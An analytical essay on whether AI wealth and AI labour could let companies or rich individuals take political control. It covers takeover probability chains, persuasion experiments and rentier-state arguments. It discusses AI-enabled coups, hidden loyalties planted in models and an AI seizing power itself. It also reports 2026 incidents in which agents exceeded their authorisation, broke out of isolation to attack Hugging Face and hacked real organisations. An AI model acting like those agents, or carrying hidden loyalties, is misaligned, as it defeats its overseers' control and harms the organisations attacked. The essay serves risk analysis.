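Anthropic and Standard Oil can be compared by market value but not by profit, because Anthropic has no steady profit to set beside Standard Oil's $83 million. Anthropic's market value is a much smaller multiple of federal receipts than Standard Oil's was, but it is a larger share of the economy. At the offering price, it was about 5% of American GDP, while Standard Oil's in 1911 was about 2%. The two comparisons differ because federal receipts have grown faster than the economy.

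Standard Oil paid politicians, including a senator from Ohio, but could not stop the government from prosecuting it. In May 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order to break it into 34 companies. Rockefeller kept his shares in them, which rose in price. By 1913 his fortune was around $900 million, more than the federal government collected that year.

The East India Company approached the scale of a state only after it gained the power to tax Bengal, and no AI company has a comparable power to force people to pay it.

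### What more money would change

Larger fortunes would matter most in small countries. At the offering price, one Anthropic founder's stock was worth about two-thirds of Georgia's 2023 GDP, a higher proportion than Ivanishvili's fortune was in 2012. Someone that rich could fund a whole opposition, as Ivanishvili did, but a Californian would lack his popularity and his legal route to standing for office.

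Rich donors such as Musk already have plenty of money to spend on American elections, so larger fortunes would probably not win them many more races. A much richer AI industry could spend heavily on every obscure primary and ballot measure at once. Money works better in those contests, though voters might also grow more hostile to AI.

Revenue on this scale would not buy command of soldiers either. A tenth of Anthropic's run rate would pay for 81,000 soldiers at $100,000 a year each, a larger force than Wagner ever had. But the company could not lawfully recruit such a force, and the government would notice the attempt long before the force was ready.

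A company's size could still make a government more reluctant to harm it, though it did not save Yukos. An American president who tried to destroy Anthropic would also hurt the chip and cloud companies that expect nearly $900 billion from it, and the pension funds that own their shares. Anthropic would gain this protection without spending anything on politics. But a government can also take control of such a company when it rescues it. In 2008 the United States saved the insurer AIG, whose collapse would have damaged banks around the world, and took almost 80% of it in return.

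## Whether AI labour would make money buy more control

An AI company could already pay for more soldiers than Wagner ever had, but it would still have to recruit them and make them obey. AI labour might remove both problems. Someone with enough money could rent computing power and have AI systems do work that now takes thousands of employees, without having to convince any employee that the work was a good idea.

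In the essay series The Intelligence Curse, L Rudolf L and Luke Drago argue that AI able to replace most workers would make money more powerful and people's work less so. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the Forethought institute, makes a similar case in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, and in a written profile, 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. With Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, she also wrote Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), on how a small group could use AI to take over a state. For a rich private person to gain control in this way, five premises have to hold:

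1. Money buys AI labour without recruiting people.
2. AI labour can do the work of administration and force.
3. AI labour obeys its buyer where people would refuse.
4. A private buyer gets more AI labour, or better, than the state does.
5. The buyer's property survives the state's response.

None of these writers lists the steps this way, and they worry at least as much about presidents and generals as about the rich. A person who wants only influence could gain from useful AI labour alone, but taking power against the state's will requires all five steps.

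### Hiring without recruiting

Talent is surprisingly hard to buy today. L Rudolf L and Drago give three reasons: employers often cannot judge ability in a field they don't know, very able people are rare, and many of them care more about a discipline or a mission than about pay. If AI systems could do the same work, a buyer could run another copy of the best one instead of searching for another exceptional person. Competition between suppliers would lower the price, and the systems would do dull work that a great mathematician would turn down.

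Hadshar adds that human organisations stop benefiting from extra staff once they reach a certain size, and that a country cannot quickly produce more people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Anyone who wants to do something on that scale must find many people who think it at least acceptable.

Suppose an AI worker runs day and night and uses $5 of computing power an hour, a hypothetical price. It would cost $43,800 a year, so $1 billion would pay for about 23,000 of them for a year. Together they would work as many hours as 96,000 people on a 40-hour week. At 50 cents an hour, the same money would buy as many hours of work as almost a million people do.

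Hadshar concedes that buyers may run short of computing power. Chip factories, data centres and power stations take years to build, so anyone who suddenly wants ten times as much capacity has to outbid other customers. AI would also need robots to do physical work, and robots cannot yet match people at most physical tasks. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which mass production might cut to below $1.

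Shortages may only delay the change. A more lasting objection is that most rich people would have to rent AI labour from a few developers, which can set terms and close accounts. The developer owns what Teece calls the bottleneck asset, so AI labour would do more for someone who controls a leading developer than for someone with the same fortune in property or oil. A buyer could instead run an open-weight model on his own chips, but it would usually be weaker.

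### Persuading voters

AI can already do the political work of talking to voters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

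The human persuaders were 56 debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, so they had good reason to try hard. The researchers later coached 43 of them with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
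| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best laypeople from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from writing more. They averaged 294 words a reply in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI system to a debater's length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted the conversation's effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

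In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser by 7 pence, compared with an unrelated chat.

These effects mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also did not detect any effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fundraising experiment.

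A separate experiment, in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), found that every chatbot tested changed opinions on immigration more than a video of a human advocate did. The video lasted a minute at most and was not interactive, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison between conversations with a chatbot and conversations with a person would be.

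Political donors are unlikely to get results like these in an election. The participants were online volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes in the first experiment, and they were judging policies, not candidates whose party they already knew. Kalla and Broockman found that ordinary campaign contact changed almost no votes in general elections. A campaign may also reach few voters this way. If one voter in twenty had such a conversation, and it raised each one's chance of voting yes by ten percentage points, the yes vote would rise by half a point. That might decide a close ballot measure, but it would not have won Ken Paxton the 2026 Texas Senate race, in which he got just under 43% of the vote despite Musk's spending.

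Opponents can buy the same persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that if both sides have equal access, the winners may be the companies that supply the models, because they decide which positions their models can be used to argue for. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

### Administration and weapons

Governments often leave legal powers unused because they lack staff. Forethought argues that cheap AI labour would let governments watch more people and enforce the law selectively against opponents. A private buyer of AI labour has no such powers. AI clerks could work out everyone's tax bill, but few people would pay it unless a law or an armed force made them. The East India Company, for example, had employed clerks in Bengal for decades before it won the right to tax the province.

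Using AI to administer a state therefore adds most to the power of someone who already holds office. It could still make a fortune more politically useful, because a tycoon who won an election, as Ivanishvili's party did, would gain a more powerful office and need fewer former bodyguards and employees to run the state for him.

Weapons will probably be automated more slowly than clerical work. Hadshar's interviewer at 80,000 Hours, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that armies buy new technology slowly, that existing suppliers resist it, and that officers distrust what they don't understand. Hadshar replied that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years under the pressure of war, and that competition between countries could drive AI adoption too. She also worries about slow adoption, because an army with little practice in checking such systems may later adopt them in a rush. A coup wouldn't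 require automating the whole army, since a small force can carry one out if the other soldiers believe it has already won.

These replies make it plausible that states will adopt AI weapons quickly, but they give much less reason to think a private buyer could. The government gave the Manhattan Project money, land and secrecy, and it owned the bombs. Forethought says that building a private army today would take many people and a lot of time, and that the state would notice and stop it. It makes an exception for a company with a near monopoly on advanced AI that builds up a large stock of factories and robots, which it could quickly switch to making weapons. Such a company would have few employees who could report it, but it would still need land, electricity and raw materials, which outsiders can see.

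### Whether AI would obey

Wallenstein's officers deserted him after the emperor dismissed him. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar believe that people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse, resign or warn others. If AI systems that answered to one person replaced them all, strikes and desertion would no longer threaten that person.

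But AI systems do not do whatever a customer asks. L Rudolf L and Drago expect AI to accept any job "at least within the bounds of their training", and the developer sets those bounds. If a developer trains its models to refuse illegal orders, a plotter would find them less willing to help than many human mercenaries. The assumption that AI will obey is safer for someone who controls the training or can remove the limits from an open-weight model.

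Developers also reported in 2026 that their models had exceeded their authorisation. OpenAI concluded that in July a swarm of its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that investigated, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part, apparently to learn how an evaluation would score them. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

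These incidents weaken the premise, though the agents at Hugging Face were pursuing a task with too little regard for its limits, which is different from a soldier refusing to shoot. A plotter might accept machines that ignored the law, but he would want them to obey an order to stop, as Prigozhin's men did when he turned his column around.

Copies of one model are also likely to share its faults. In a human force, some soldiers obey while others hesitate, but a thousand copies might all obey or all fail in the same way. 80,000 Hours notes that people who doubt their AI's loyalty may be less willing to attempt a takeover with it. Forethought answers that someone might wrongly trust the system and go ahead. The coup could then succeed until the AI seized power for itself.

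The buyer also has to know whose orders the system follows. Forethought warns that a developer could give its models a hidden loyalty that ordinary testing might miss. A rich person who had not built the system would run the same risk as an army that bought it.

### Outbuying the state

Developers use their newest models internally for months before they sell them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think this lead could matter much more once AI speeds up AI research, because a few months might then bring as much progress as several years do now. They also expect rising costs to reduce the number of competitors. Developers may never sell the most dangerous abilities, such as advanced hacking, partly for good safety reasons, in which case only a few executives and officials would have access to them.

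A government can usually buy the same systems as anyone else, and the largest governments have far more money than any company. American defence and intelligence agencies were using Claude by 2024, well before the dispute over its terms. A government can also test models before release, or compel a developer to supply them. Forethought advises armies to develop their AI systems with models from several independent companies, so that no single supplier can compromise all of them.

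Governments may still use their advantages badly. The Department of War, for example, cut itself off from one of the leading AI developers over two contract terms. Small countries also have less to spend. Spending $1 billion a year on AI labour would amount to about a tenth of Georgia's state budget. But even a small government may get help from larger ones. The 2004 plot against Equatorial Guinea's president failed after South African intelligence learned of it and Zimbabwe arrested the mercenaries.

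A rich person might therefore outbuy a small, isolated state, but only a developer with a long lead over all its rivals would have much chance against the United States. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that such a lead may not appear. Automated research may speed up progress less than expected, competitors may catch up, and commercial pressure may lead developers to keep releasing good models to the public.

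### Keeping the property

L Rudolf L and Drago expect people who own a lot of capital when AI replaces labour to keep their advantage permanently. They cite *The Great Leveler*, Walter Scheidel's history of inequality, which attributes every large reduction in inequality to total war, violent revolution, state collapse or pandemics. But a government can take wealth from individual owners without making the country more equal. Russia broke up the oil company Yukos in peacetime, and Saudi Arabia took property from the men it held in the Ritz-Carlton, but both countries remained very unequal.

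A state can easily find an AI company's data centres. A large one can use as much electricity as a city and cannot be moved quickly, and an official can have its power cut off. An owner could spread data centres over several countries, but each government would control those on its own territory, just as Western governments were able to freeze rich Russians' assets in 2022.

An AI developer's skilled staff now give it some protection, because they might resign if the government seized the company. If AI systems did most of their work, the government would seize the workforce along with the buildings. Automation could therefore make seizure easier, unless the owner had trained the systems not to work for anyone else.

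Officials may not want to confiscate anything. Hadshar expects some redistribution, but she thinks capable companies with bad intentions might capture a government very quickly, or the richest people might have enough money to buy off anyone who could oppose them. Khodorkovsky's fortune did not protect him in that way. An owner who relies on bribes or goodwill also has to keep renewing them, since the next president may favour other people.

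### The takeover chain with AI on both sides

We can combine these points using the invented chain of probabilities for a private takeover. The first row of the table is the original case, in which the force is human.

| Invented case | Force raised | State fails to forestall it | Force obeys | Others stand aside | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human force | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.024 |
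| Obedient AI force | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.072 |
| Obedient AI force, and a state with its own AI | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0144 |
| Obedient AI force, and a plot that few people know about | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1296 |

Raising obedience from 0.3 to 0.9 triples the plotter's chance of success, from 2.4% to 7.2%. Spending more on human recruits could raise that chance only to 3%, so AI labour would be a much better purchase if it did obey. But if the state also used AI to search for plots, and this raised its chance of catching the plotter in time from 50% to 90%, his chance of success would be 1.44%, lower than the original 2.4%. The gain from AI labour disappears once the state's chance of catching him reaches about 83%.

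AI could also make plots harder to discover, because fewer people would have to know about them. If each person again has a 2% chance of giving the plot away, cutting the number who know from 50 to five raises the chance that it stays secret from 36% to 90% (0.98⁵). With a 90% chance of secrecy, the chance of success is 13%, as shown in the last row of the table. This estimate assumes that the state could discover the plot only through people, but an AI force would leave other traces, such as orders for machines and electricity.

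A president who plans to seize full power has a similar advantage, because he controls the systems that search for plots. L Rudolf L and Drago call AI's net effect on the ease of coups "uncertain". Fewer people would have to go along with an order, but a state could also program its weapons to limit who may give them orders. Both effects depend on who controls the state's systems, so someone who spends a fortune on winning office could gain more from AI than someone who spends it on machines to attack the state.

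### Governments that live on AI taxes

Owners of AI wealth might gain power without any takeover if governments came to depend on that wealth for revenue. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if it gets most of its income from a narrow source, such as oil, and little from its citizens' work. Most governments now have a practical reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content, because workers fund the government through taxes and can go on strike. L Rudolf L, Drago and Hadshar fear that this reason would disappear if AI did the work.

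Hadshar imagines a future in which rich democracies still hold elections, but small party groups choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems. Voters then pick whoever promises the largest payments, while a few oligarchs decide on foreign policy and investment.

Research on oil gives the analogy some support. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that such countries might have been undemocratic anyway. They compared each country with its own past over much longer periods and found no general harm to democracy from oil. In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that oil began to hinder democracy only in the 1970s, when governments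 took control of it from foreign companies.

If Andersen and Ross are right, oil money mostly strengthened the rulers who collected it. The companies lost power when governments took over their oilfields. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might need its citizens less without having to obey the companies. It would depend on them for revenue, but that would also give it a strong reason to take them over. The owners would have the most leverage if they could credibly threaten to move their companies elsewhere.

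Norway is the usual evidence that a democracy can survive oil wealth, and L Rudolf L and Drago describe their best case as a richer, more static and more unequal Norway. Hadshar suggests that Norway succeeded because its democratic institutions were strong before the oil arrived, and because oil supplies a smaller share of its revenue than in countries that have suffered more. From memory, she put the share at about 30% in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea.

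Norway's example cannot show which explanation is right, because the country had both advantages. It had universal suffrage by 1913, more than fifty years before it found large amounts of oil. It has also never become a rentier state in the strict sense, because it still taxes its citizens heavily and saves its oil income in a national fund, of which the government aims to spend only about 3% a year on average.

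Oil paid for most of Alaska's general state spending for decades, and the legislature abolished the personal income tax in 1980. Elections continued, but oil money corrupted some elected officials. In 2007 the head of Veco, an oil services company, pleaded guilty to bribing legislators over oil taxes, and the legislature raised those taxes later that year. Alaska was also subject to federal courts and prosecutors that did not depend on its oil, whereas a national government that relied on AI taxes would have no similar institutions above it.

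The United States is far from that position. To supply half of today's federal receipts through the 21% corporate tax, AI companies would need taxable profits of about $12.4 trillion a year, or roughly 40% of American GDP. Higher tax rates would lower that figure. So would a collapse in wage taxes, but the government would then have less money overall.

The main objection to the rentier argument is that rich countries already support many people who do not work. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point to the large payments that developed countries make to elderly, disabled and destitute people, and see no reason why they must end. Hadshar replies that values alone are a weak protection, since rich countries give very little to the poor abroad. Pensions are also popular with workers who expect to retire, but workers would lose much of their bargaining power if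 AI took their jobs.

Trammell and Ho compare ways to make people less dependent on the goodwill of those who own AI. A government could buy shares through a national fund, as Norway does, or give shares directly to citizens, who would then have votes in the companies as well as an income. At the extreme, each citizen might own some machinery and be able to switch it off, as workers can now strike. Any of these would reduce the share of capital, and of the political power that comes with it, held by a few owners.

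### Growing faster than rivals can unite

A company with a lasting monopoly on the best AI might also grow faster than everyone else until it owned nearly everything and nobody could stop it. *Extreme power concentration* calls this "outgrowing the world". No company now earns even 1% of the world's income.

The forum post *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* argues that an actor's ability to gain power depends on growing faster than its rivals can unite. It attributes the early victories of Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan to moving faster than their opponents could coordinate. When their expansion slowed, even enemies as bitter as the United States and the Soviet Union had time to join forces against Germany. A company would reach "escape velocity" if, before its rivals could unite, it became too strong for them to stop.

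Suppose a company starts with one sixty-fourth of its rivals' combined strength, and the rivals stay the same size. It has to double six times to match them. If it doubles every year, the rivals have six years to unite, but if it doubles every three months, they have 18 months. A coalition that takes two years to form would stop the slower company but not the faster one.

The post's main evidence of such speed is that Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months, doubling about every two months. Between August and October 2026, it was doubling only every nine and a half months. Even if it doubled every year while the rest of the world economy grew by 3% a year, Anthropic's revenue would take about 11 years to equal everyone else's output. Revenue is also a poor measure of strength, because much of it goes to suppliers and it doesn't give a company command of an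 army.

Rivals have also started to respond. The post mentions a price war begun by Meta and a joint move by large AI companies in favour of open-weight models, and it interprets the government's dispute with Anthropic as another attempt to limit the company. A reader's comment under the post gives a reason to expect further concentration, which is that copies of one developer's AI may cooperate better with each other than with a competitor's, so a very large company might not become as clumsy as large companies do today.

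Hadshar gives several reasons why a coalition might fail to form even though almost everyone would benefit from one. Events may move too fast, companies may hide what their systems can do, and people may be more worried about war or unemployment. Wealthy people who could resist may accept a share of the profits instead. Russia's oligarchs did not unite even when each had reason to fear arrest.

But the oligarchs faced a state that already had police and courts. A company trying to outgrow its rivals has neither, and the government of the country where it operates can act against it without waiting for a coalition. The United States broke up Standard Oil this way, but the lawsuit took about four and a half years. In that time, a company that doubled every three months would grow to more than 200,000 times its original size.
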